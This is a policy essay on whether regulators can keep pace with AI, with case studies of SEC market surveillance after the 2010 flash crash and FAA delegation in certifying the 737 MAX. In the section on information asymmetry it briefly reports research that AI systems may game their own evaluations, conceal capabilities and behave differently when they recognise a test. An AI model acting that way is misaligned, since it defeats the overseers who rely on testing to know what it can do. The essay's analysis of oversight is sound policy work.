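# Can Regulatory Capacity Grow as Fast as the AI Systems It Oversees?

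## What regulatory capacity is and how to tell whether it keeps up

Regulatory capacity is an overseer's ability to do its job, whether that is licensing a reactor, reading a drug trial or examining a bank's loans. It always depends on staff, expertise, information, money, legal powers and speed. For artificial intelligence, the others may matter more than legal powers, which public debate tends to focus on because legislatures vote on them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, release new ones every few months, while the agencies that oversee them hire people and write rules at the usual pace of government. Whether capacity can grow as fast as the systems can partly be calculated, and older industries also offer evidence.

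A regulator's performance depends on more than its legal powers. *Capacity in regulation* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) notes that regulators with similar statutory powers have performed rather differently, and draws attention to their resources: the amount and stability of their funding, the number and skill of their staff, and their ability to obtain and process information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), which coded 409 laws and policies on online misinformation, similarly concludes that their effect also depended on whether institutions could enforce them consistently, though it bases this on illustrative cases rather than a measurement. Its count does show that powers, at least, can multiply quickly, since governments produced 71 of these laws and policies in 2025, up from 11 in 2016.

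### How a shortage in one part wastes the others

Regulatory capacity depends partly on staff. The US Federal Trade Commission has wide authority over deceptive business practices, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes its limited ability to police "dark patterns", online designs that manipulate users, because no agency can pursue every violation. Regulators also need expertise, which headcount doesn't measure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and finds the staffing gap particularly acute in knowledge of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An office with many capable lawyers may still have nobody who can tell a good safety test of an agent from a bad one.

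Experts in turn need information, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. Budgets can also limit capacity. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and relaxed rules, often cost six figures or more per programme, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila. An agency with the authority to run a sandbox and companies eager to join may still be unable to fund it.

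Conversely, a regulator can have able staff but lack powers. In 2023 the UK planned to have its existing regulators apply a set of AI principles, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) warned that many of them would be unable to force developers and users to comply with all of the principles. Staff at such a regulator can diagnose a problem but only ask for it to be fixed. Regulators can also be too slow. Dickinson describes a rule against one form of online deception that has become useless, or even counterproductive, by the time it takes effect.

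So the parts of regulatory capacity combine more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up, and an overseer gains most by adding to whichever part is scarcest. This makes capacity hard to score from documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its best mark for resources to a policy that specifies dedicated funding and requires technical, legal and ethical expertise. Those criteria are sensible, but a country could meet them before hiring anyone.

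### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. One root of the idea is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early ignorance is hard to avoid because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only once people have deployed it and scaled it up. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and his remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling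 complain that those who cite the dilemma rarely engage with these remedies or the rest of his work.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in 2011 that regulation falls behind technology because legislatures gridlock, rulemaking slows down and courts take years. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none. He summarized the problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), saying that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

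Marchant's problem and Collingridge's often appear together, but they are different. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would escape Marchant's but still face Collingridge's, because it would not know what to put in the law. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, close to Collingridge's, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

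Dickinson rejects the premise that law should keep up with technology. He argues that lawmakers have overreacted to new technology since the printing press, and that general law (fraud, contract, liability for harm) adapts better through the courts than special statutes do. His main example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers, but as computers spread, its broad wording could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. The example is a fair warning about hasty drafting, but it is weaker evidence against the need for regulatory capacity. Dickinson himself notes, following the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, that broad standards such as "reasonableness" take little work to write but a lot to apply. A country that took his advice would still need enforcers and courts able to find out what an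 AI system did and whether its maker had been careless.

### Information asymmetry and capture

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a company knows about its product and what its overseer knows. The usual remedy is disclosure, which narrows the gap by making the company hand over its test results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure assumes the overseer could understand the product once it had the information, and that disclosure loses most of its effect when an AI system can game its own evaluations and conceal what it can do. The paper also borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between the expertise needed to talk credibly with specialists, which AI regulators rely on today, and the expertise needed to do the specialists' work.

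If that argument is fully right, hiring and bigger budgets cannot close part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. But in the same paper they class workforce shortfalls and late implementation as ordinary regulatory strain, and the usual remedies still apply to those problems.

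Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Von Knebel distinguishes material capture (donations, jobs) from cultural capture, where officials come to identify with the industry, and from information capture, where companies flood an agency with complex material or show it only selected material. Information capture is tied to capacity because an agency with too few staff to check a claim has to accept it, and so depends on the firms it is supposed to question.

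Evidence is mixed on whether the "revolving door" between agencies and industry makes regulators more lenient. Von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year of office. When an overseer misses a defect, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it lacked the capacity to find the defect or was captured and unwilling to look, and the two problems need different remedies.

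### The coverage ratio

A simple measure helps to tell whether an overseer is keeping up. The coverage ratio is the work it can review in a year divided by the work that needs review:

coverage = (staff × reviews per staff member) ÷ workload

From one year to the next, the ratio changes by the factor

(1 + staff growth) × (1 + productivity growth) ÷ (1 + workload growth)

where productivity means reviews per staff member. Suppose that 100 people each complete 10 reviews a year and that 1,000 products need review, so that coverage is complete. Now let the workload grow by 40% a year, and staff and productivity by 10% each (round numbers for illustration, not estimates). After one year coverage is 1.10 × 1.10 ÷ 1.40, or about 86% of where it started. After five years it is about 48%. The agency by then has 161 people who complete some 2,600 reviews a year, more than two and a half times the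 original number, which most public bodies would count as a triumph. But about 5,400 products need review, and some 2,800 of them get none.

If staff still grew by 10% a year, productivity would have to rise by about 27% a year (1.40 ÷ 1.10) to keep up. Staff and productivity are interchangeable in the formula, so an agency that relied on hiring, with productivity growing at 10%, would need 27% more staff every year and would pass 330 people in the fifth year.

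How fast the workload grows depends a good deal on what the law counts. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above that threshold at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. That is growth of nearly 60% a year. If an overseer responsible for all of these models increased its staff and productivity by 10% a year each, its coverage at the end of 2028 would be a little over a third of its original level.

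If the threshold instead moves with the frontier and covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, and the same overseer's capacity would grow faster than its workload. This choice of definition makes more difference than any plausible hiring plan. But a moving threshold drops older models as larger ones appear, which doesn't make a dangerous model safe. The forecasts also don't translate directly into an agency's caseload, because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe, while companies that modify existing models may add to the count.

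The ratio is crude in other ways. It counts every review equally, although reviews get harder as products grow more complex. If models can recognise a test, a competent evaluator may need longer to reach the same confidence as before, so productivity falls even though the work is no worse. A regulator can also easily raise reviews per person by reviewing less carefully. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes the capacity to oversee AI research inside companies from the oversight that people actually achieve, because cost or negligence can leave capacity idle. The ratio also captures mainly monitoring and enforcement, which is one of the four kinds of capacity that Lodge and Mennicken list, along with analysing trends, running regulatory processes and coordinating with others.

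Some omissions make matters look worse than they are. Risk is uneven across an industry, and where a few firms account for most of it, an overseer that reviews half the products may cover nearly all of the risk, provided it knows which half to pick. An overseer also doesn't have to match an industry's size, because it can check a sample and require companies to produce the evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* cites the 30 employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, as a sign of how thin the AI Office's expertise is by comparison. A more hopeful reading is that 30 specialists are enough to do serious evaluations of this kind.

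### Ways to raise capacity, and the cases that test them

An overseer can try to raise its coverage by enlarging its staff through hiring and user fees (payments from regulated companies that fund their own oversight). It can also try to help each person do more with better data and tools, including AI. It can delegate checks to a company's own staff or a private body, at the risk that knowledge of the product builds up outside the agency. Regulators can also share specialists, which The Alan Turing Institute's *Common regulatory capacity for AI* explored in interviews with staff at UK regulators of different sizes. Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, expects no single method to suffice and recommends combining imperfect ones while compensating for the flaws of each.

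Six American episodes show these methods in use, or what happened without them. Overseers fell behind in high-frequency trading (automated trading in fractions of a second), the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the supervision of banks before 2008. They rebuilt their capacity, or kept it roughly in step with what they oversaw, in bank stress tests after 2008, drug review funded by user fees, and nuclear inspection after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The episodes were chosen by outcome, to compare failures with recoveries, and with a preference for those with an extensive public record.

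That introduces a bias, because a crash or a bank collapse produces hearings, commissions and inspectors' reports, whereas nobody investigates an agency that did its job for 30 years. Even the recoveries have the same bias, since the stress tests and the nuclear reforms both followed a disaster. The six can therefore show how overseers lose and regain capacity, but not how often. They probably also understate errors of excessive caution. Dickinson observes that a regulator who approves a harmful drug takes public blame, while patients who never received a useful one are impossible to count. Experiments on inspectors and auditors offer a partial check, because a random draw or an accident of history determines which firms get closer scrutiny, regardless of whether anything later went wrong.

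## The SEC and high-frequency trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees American stock markets but leaves most of the daily monitoring to others. Every stock exchange is by law a "self-regulatory organization" that must police its own members, and so is FINRA, the national association of brokers. The SEC writes rules, supervises these organizations and brings some cases itself. This delegation suited a market in which most trading in a stock took place on one exchange, whose staff could see nearly all of it. After 2005, trading in each stock spread across dozens of venues and became too fast for a person to follow, and by 2010 nobody, including the SEC, could see the whole market.

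### From one floor to dozens of venues

Schapiro (2011), then the SEC's chair, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony on the President's FY 2012 Budget Request for the SEC* that a decade earlier traders had handled most share volume by hand, on an exchange floor or over the telephone. By 2011 machines executed nearly all orders, and the fastest venues could accept an order, act on it and reply in less than a thousandth of a second. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks had fallen from nearly 80% to 22% in about five years. The rest went to 15 public exchanges, more than 30 "dark pools" (private venues that do not display their orders), three electronic networks and more than 200 brokers who filled customers' orders in-house.

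The SEC had helped to bring this about. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), Rule 611 of the SEC's Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, requires trading venues to have procedures against "trade-throughs", which are trades at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. The rule protected only prices that a computer could reach immediately and automatically. An exchange where a human specialist took several seconds to answer therefore had to automate, or other venues could ignore its quotes. A new exchange could attract orders from its first day by showing the best price, because its rivals were not allowed to trade at a worse one.

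When a share trades in many places, its price is often slightly out of line in one of them for a fraction of a second, and the trader with the fastest computer collects the difference. Speed also protects firms that offer to buy and sell on many exchanges. If someone buys up the shares offered at $20.00 on one exchange, such a firm wants to cancel its own $20.00 offers everywhere else before the next order reaches them. That is why high-frequency traders send so many orders and cancel most of them.

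By 2010 high-frequency trading firms had largely replaced the human dealers who used to stand between buyers and sellers, which explains much of their share of volume. Suppose an investor sells to such a firm and the firm resells to another investor a few seconds later. That makes two trades with the firm on one side of each, so it accounts for half of all the buying and selling. Trades between two such firms push the share higher. Schapiro could only estimate the share, at more than 50% of equity volume, because no statute defined a high-frequency trader and the SEC's data often did not show who had traded.

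Regulation NMS cannot fully explain the growth of high-frequency trading. High-frequency firms were also very active in stock index futures, which traded on a single exchange with no trade-through rule, and the share of automated trading was rising before 2005. Paul Atkins, who voted against the trade-through rule for stocks as a commissioner, now chairs the SEC. The agency proposed eliminating the rule in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026) reports. The rule encouraged trading to spread across venues that the SEC then had to oversee, and Congress did not enlarge the agency to match.

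### Staff against volume

Schapiro told the senators that the SEC's budget was frozen or shrinking from 2005 to 2007, and that the agency lost 10% of its staff as a result. Its spending on new information technology fell by about half between 2005 and 2009, when it was also supervising the largest investment banks. Staff numbers returned to their 2005 level only around the time she spoke, while trading volume had more than doubled over the decade.

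If staffing stays level while the workload doubles, the coverage ratio halves unless each person does more work, which is hard at an agency that has just halved its technology spending. Trading volume is a loose measure of workload, though, because SEC staff do not review trades one at a time. Schapiro gave a closer measure for another of the agency's jobs, examining investment advisers. In 2011 the SEC could fund 12 examiners for every trillion dollars that advisers managed, down 37% from 19 six years earlier. This measure is also imperfect, because rising share prices increase the assets without increasing the number of advisers to examine. Schapiro was also asking for $1.407 billion, so she had a strong reason to choose figures that made the agency look underfunded.

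Her description of the SEC's tools for collecting data and watching markets as "wholly inadequate to the task" is harder to attribute to salesmanship. A year earlier, the agency had publicly discovered that they were inadequate.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. By early afternoon the main indexes were down about 4%. The crash that followed began with a futures contract called the E-mini S&P 500, which lets traders bet on or insure against moves in the 500 largest US stocks. A separate agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures, and its staff investigated the crash together with SEC staff.

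At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) names Waddell & Reed of Kansas as the company widely reported to be the seller. Waddell & Reed had said in May that it was only one of perhaps 250 investors in the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything.

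High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press account of the agencies' final report. Such firms avoid holding positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the fund's program. They also traded more than 27,000 contracts with one another in the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Investigators compared this to a game of hot potato. The selling program responded to the heavy trading by selling faster, as if the market could absorb more. Meanwhile, the standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their value that morning.

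At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's own software detected that the next trades would set off a cascade of automatic sell orders and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price began to recover.

But individual shares were still falling. Many automated traders had switched themselves off when prices moved too far, and in some stocks the only remaining offers were "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that dealers post to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept. Orders to sell at any price were filled at those prices. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, while the other 14% fell further, a few of them to a penny. Some shares sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300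 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. About 70% of the securities that fell that far were exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that trade like a single stock. The Dow Jones index had been down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, but most prices had returned to sensible levels by about 3 p.m.

### A dispute that the data did not settle

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that traders doubted from the start the official account that the fund's sale triggered the crash. CME, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the fund sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. The agencies' own staff had noted in May that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before without a crash. In reply, the final report emphasized that the fund completed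 this sale in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

The role of high-frequency firms is clearer. Account-level records show that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days, even while prices were plunging. They did not start the fall, but they probably deepened it, because firms that resell what they buy within minutes cannot absorb a large one-way sale.

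In 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department brought charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of "spoofing", or misleading other traders with large orders he meant to cancel, on many days including 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders added to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that afternoon, but he turned off his main program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and many economists doubt that he had much effect. The official explanation in 2010 had not cited spoofing as a cause.

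These explanations are compatible, and the cause was probably some mixture of a nervous market with few buyers, a carelessly set up program, and fast intermediaries unwilling to take on risk. The case also raises doubts about regulators' capacity, because prosecutors took five years to charge a man whose orders had been in the exchange's records all along.

### Why one afternoon took 147 days

The agencies published a preliminary report 12 days after the crash, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010), which accompanied the final report. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to 30 September, 147 days after a disturbance that lasted about half an hour.

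Part of the trouble was the amount of data. According to the preliminary report, staff had to work through thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. But the report also contains evidence that fragmentation mattered more. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange with one order book, and within 12 days of the crash CFTC staff had identified the ten largest holders on each side of the market, found the big seller among them and established that it traded from about 2:32 to 2:51. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, had described some of this to a House subcommittee on 11 May, five days after the crash. High-frequency traders were as fast in futures as in shares, so speed alone can hardly explain why stock trading took so much longer to reconstruct.

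On the stock side, each exchange kept its own records in its own format, often with gaps. Investigators had to collect the files, translate them and match up orders that had passed through several venues. The records often did not identify the trader, so the SEC had to ask brokers, who took days or weeks to answer. Its main tool was the "electronic blue sheet", a system from the late 1980s that had replaced paper questionnaires printed on blue forms. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment, explains that blue sheets cover only completed trades and leave out orders, changes and cancellations. They therefore miss most of the activity of traders who cancel most of their orders, and they would not show a spoofer's false orders, which are meant never to become trades.

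The SEC had the legal power to demand nearly all of this information but could not assemble it in less than several months.

### Fixes that did not need the full picture

In June 2010, about five weeks after the crash and before it had an explanation, the SEC approved automatic halts for individual stocks. At first these stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC also worked with the exchanges and FINRA on clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades and on an effective ban on stub quotes. These measures take little effort to oversee because an exchange's computer applies them at the speed of the market, and nobody has to know why a price is falling to pause trading. The halts do have side effects. On 24 August 2015, the version that had replaced the original stopped trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and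 critics argued that this had made it harder for prices to recover.

The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous or excessive orders before they reach the market, whether the orders come from clients or from the brokers' own desks. Some brokers had been renting their exchange connections to fast-trading clients whose orders went through unchecked, a practice the rule effectively banned.

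A trading error at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed the strengths and limits of such a rule. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held obsolete code. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, and a rival later took it over.

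The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's trading system failed. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened that day, and nobody acted on them. In October 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. The rule gave the SEC a clear basis for punishment, but the agency would have had to examine Knight's controls to learn beforehand that they were weak, and it oversaw more than 5,000 broker-dealers. Still, the loss fell on Knight's shareholders, who had far more than $12 million at stake in getting the controls right.

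### MIDAS, a system bought off the shelf

The SEC took two approaches to monitoring the market directly. The quicker was to buy a version of software that Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, had built to collect and analyse the data feeds that exchanges sell to fast traders. The SEC called it MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System) and had it running in January 2013. It took in about a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond.

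With MIDAS, SEC staff could see roughly as much of the market as a well-equipped trading firm, and they could check claims about cancelled orders or sudden price jumps within hours. The agency gained this ability quickly because it bought a tool that traders already relied on, along with the expertise behind it, instead of inventing its own.

However, the feeds that traders use show what reaches an exchange's order book but not who sent it, which investigators need to know. The SEC concedes that even MIDAS, which combines many feeds, does not let regulators follow an order from the customer through one or more brokers to its execution or cancellation. MIDAS could show that someone had flooded the market with orders and withdrawn them, but the SEC still had to ask who had done it.

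### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC's slower response was the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a system to track every order in US shares and listed options from start to finish. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, adopted the plan as Rule 613 in 2012, and approved a detailed design in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the proposal.

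A broker that receives an order reports it to the system with an identifying number. If the broker passes the order to another firm, both report the transfer, and the exchange that receives the order reports the outcome. Each night the system uses these numbers to link all the reports on an order and gives them a single identifier. An investigator can then retrieve the full history of one order, or all of one customer's orders across every broker and exchange, without having to request records from the firms.

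Much of the delay arose because the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the system jointly instead of building it itself. The exchanges compete with one another, and most are run for profit. The group picked Thesys, an affiliate of Tradeworx, as contractor, missed the November 2017 deadline to begin reporting, and in 2019 replaced Thesys with a subsidiary of FINRA. Each exchange has one vote on the committee in charge, and because a few companies own most of the exchanges, four groups held 21 of the 27 votes by FINRA's count in 2025. Brokers, who supply much of the data and pay much of the bill, have only a non-voting advisory committee.

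The finished audit trail would not show how the flash crash began. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would include neither the fund's E-mini sale nor Sarao's orders. Investigators could now reconstruct the collapse of individual stocks far faster and look for spoofing in shares. But to trace the connection between the stock and futures markets, which staff listed first among their hypotheses in May 2010, they would still need two agencies' separate records.

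### What the audit trail costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, nearly four and a half times as much. Atkins has said the costs "have ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

The amount of data grew even more. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. In 2024 the trail took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. Dividing the costs by these volumes gives a different impression from the budgets alone:

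| | Annual cost | Volume | Cost per trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approved in 2016 | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion records | about $3.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million | 154 trillion events (2024) | about $1.6 million |
| Budget for 2026 | $156 million | 154 trillion events (2024) | about $1.0 million |

The comparison is rough. The lower two rows pair a later year's budget with 2024 volumes, the latest in the SEC's release, so the true unit costs are lower still if traffic has kept growing. A bigger problem is that the SEC compares "records" with "events" as if they were the same thing, and they may not be. An event is something that happens to an order, such as its arrival or cancellation, while a record is an entry in a database. Two firms may each report the same transfer, and a record may hold something other than an order event, such as a published price. If one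 record in the 2016 plan corresponded to about 2.4 events, the 2025 budget would represent no saving per unit. That is possible, so the size of the fall in unit cost is uncertain, but volume has grown too much for a difference in counting to explain all of the growth.

Falling unit costs are also less of an achievement than they look, because computing and storage became much cheaper for everyone in those years. Part of the drop from $248 million to $156 million comes from doing less. The SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking orders and the requirements for reprocessing late reports, providing a search tool and retaining data. It also allowed lighter treatment of options dealers' quotes, a source of some of the fastest growth. The median daily number of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, or about 50% a year.

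Dealers can add to the trail's workload at almost no cost to themselves. When a share's price moves, their computers may revise quotes on hundreds of options linked to it, and the trail has to receive, check, link and store those revisions. The trail's fees don't discourage this, because exchanges and brokers pay based on the number of shares traded. A firm that sends a million quotes and makes one trade pays only for that trade. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether fees should instead be based on message traffic or another measure of the burden each firm creates. Such a charge would give firms a reason to limit the workload they create.

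### The privacy objection

A database of every investor's trades also raises privacy and security concerns. The original design would have stored customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers with their trading histories. Randall reports that the American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group that has led the opposition, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" open to warrantless government searches and foreign hackers. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports talk of an "Orwellian" threat, and Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support* describes a demand that the SEC destroy information it has already collected. The SEC's own lapse in handling sensitive data strengthened the critics' case.

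The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the exempted data they had stored.

The trail now identifies each customer only by a code. Staff with a specific regulatory purpose can still see that one unnamed customer placed a set of suspicious orders through three brokers, which was close to impossible in 2010. To get the customer's name, they must ask the brokers, through blue sheets or individual requests. This seems a reasonable compromise, because investigators need names in relatively few cases and can now see the trading patterns that show them where to look. But having to request names restores some of the delay that the trail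 was supposed to remove, and the old blue-sheet system has to stay in service.

### Who pays, and who decides

The courts have unsettled the trail more than the privacy campaign has. The exchanges first funded it by lending to their joint company, and in September 2023 the SEC approved a plan to recover the money through fees. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) reports the brokers' complaint that over 80% of the cost would fall on them. The American Securities Association sued, and on 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the funding order. The judges faulted the SEC for failing to justify letting exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers, and for relying on an outdated cost analysis. They left the trail in place, and the exchanges kept it running on reserves they had collected under the cancelled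 order.

On 16 March 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) introduced a new arrangement under which exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers each pay a third of the cost, and an exchange may not directly bill its members for its own share. The association challenged the order in the same appeals court within days. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all, and in February 2026 the judge agreed to keep that case on hold until July.

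The dispute over funding shares is also about who controls the trail. Citadel Securities (2025), one of the largest automated traders, objected that the SEC keeps the trail out of its budget even though it is an SEC project, and quoted two commissioners who described it as operating "outside the direct oversight or authorization of Congress". On this view, an agency that does not have to ask for the money has little reason to weigh each feature against its cost. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main trade group for brokers and banks, blames the exchanges' committee for "insular decision making" and calls for the SEC to take over. The SEC had maintained that securities law entitles it to order the trail and that its funding model was reasonable.

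By August 2026 Atkins had sided with the critics. *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that Atkins planned to rescind the 2012 rule, Rule 613, and to assess whether the agency had the resources to take over the system. On 20 November the SEC proposed repealing the rule and having exchanges and brokers report much the same data directly to the SEC or an operator it chooses, with Congress paying through the SEC's annual budget. The proposal would end the governing role of 29 exchanges and associations, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Several large traders and exchanges, including Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe, had asked for congressional funding, as had FINRA.

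The proposal still has one technical limitation, because it would only require most firms to set their clocks to within 50 milliseconds of official time. A fast exchange can respond to dozens of orders in that interval, so when two brokers' records conflict over which order came first, the audit trail may not show which did.

Investors would probably go on paying much as they do now, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on the exchanges, which pass them to brokers, who pass them to customers. But Congress could refuse the money, which would be a larger change. The trail's 2026 budget equals about 11% of the SEC's entire budget request for 2012, so when money was tight it would compete with examiners and lawyers for funds. Congress held the agency's budget flat or cut it for three years after 2005, just as trading was speeding up. A repeat would strain the trail,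 because its workload depends on traders' computers. The trail's volume grew by about 19% a year between 2022 and 2024. At that pace, a flat budget would be enough only if the cost per trillion events fell by about 16% every year. Otherwise the SEC would have to collect or keep less data.

Randall reports that the restructuring is meant to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. If that cut is measured from the 2026 budget of $156 million, the audit trail would have to run on less than $56 million a year, about what the SEC expected in 2016, with at least ten times the traffic. Most of the saving has already happened if it is measured from the original 2025 budget.

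The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule. Under the March 2026 order, the exchanges cannot charge brokers for the trail after 31 March 2028.

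## The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every airliner made in the United States, and it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. This goes further than the SEC's reliance on exchanges, which mostly police other companies, because a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA judges Boeing's own work. Air travel became very safe under this arrangement. But in 2017 the arrangement also let through flight-control software that played a central part in two crashes, which killed 346 people.

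### How an airliner is certified

The FAA approves airliners in two stages. It issues a type certificate for the design, then an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built, which confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

To get a type certificate, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply. It then submits plans for showing that the design meets each rule, through calculations, ground tests or flights, and spends about five years carrying them out. In the last stages, as a National Academies study describes them, an FAA board reviews the open items and authorizes the agency's own pilots to begin test flights. The FAA issues the certificate at a final meeting, once the design has met every requirement.

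The FAA reviews a new version of a certified aircraft less extensively than an entirely new design. Under the Changed Product Rule, it reassesses the parts that have changed and whatever those changes affect. The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this rule, as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it had certified in 1967. Boeing applied in June 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017.

The company must show that a design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. Since 1958, federal law has let the FAA delegate much of that finding to "designees", private people authorized to act on its behalf. According to *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the FAA had about 13,600 designees in 18 programmes that covered much more than aircraft design. They did about 90% of certification work. The GAO called this use of designees the programmes' key strength,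 because it freed the FAA's few specialists for the most safety-critical tasks.

### What auditors found in 1993

Eleven years earlier, the same audit agency had examined how delegation affected the FAA's own staff. Mead (1993), in *Aircraft Certification*, told a House subcommittee that the FAA now delegated up to 95% of certification activities. The figure came from an internal FAA study of one aircraft, the Boeing 747-400, so it is the top of the range, not an average. FAA staff estimated that the share had been 70% to 75% in the early 1980s.

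Aircraft had become much more complicated. Boeing officials estimated that certifying a new design took up to five times as much work as in the late 1950s, and they expected to file twice as many test reports and analyses for the 777 as they had for the 747-400 a few years before. The FAA handled the extra work almost entirely by adding designees. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on airliner design rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots in the field rose from 89 to 117. The FAA staff also had to monitor aircraft already in service and help write rules, both of which the agency ranked above certification.

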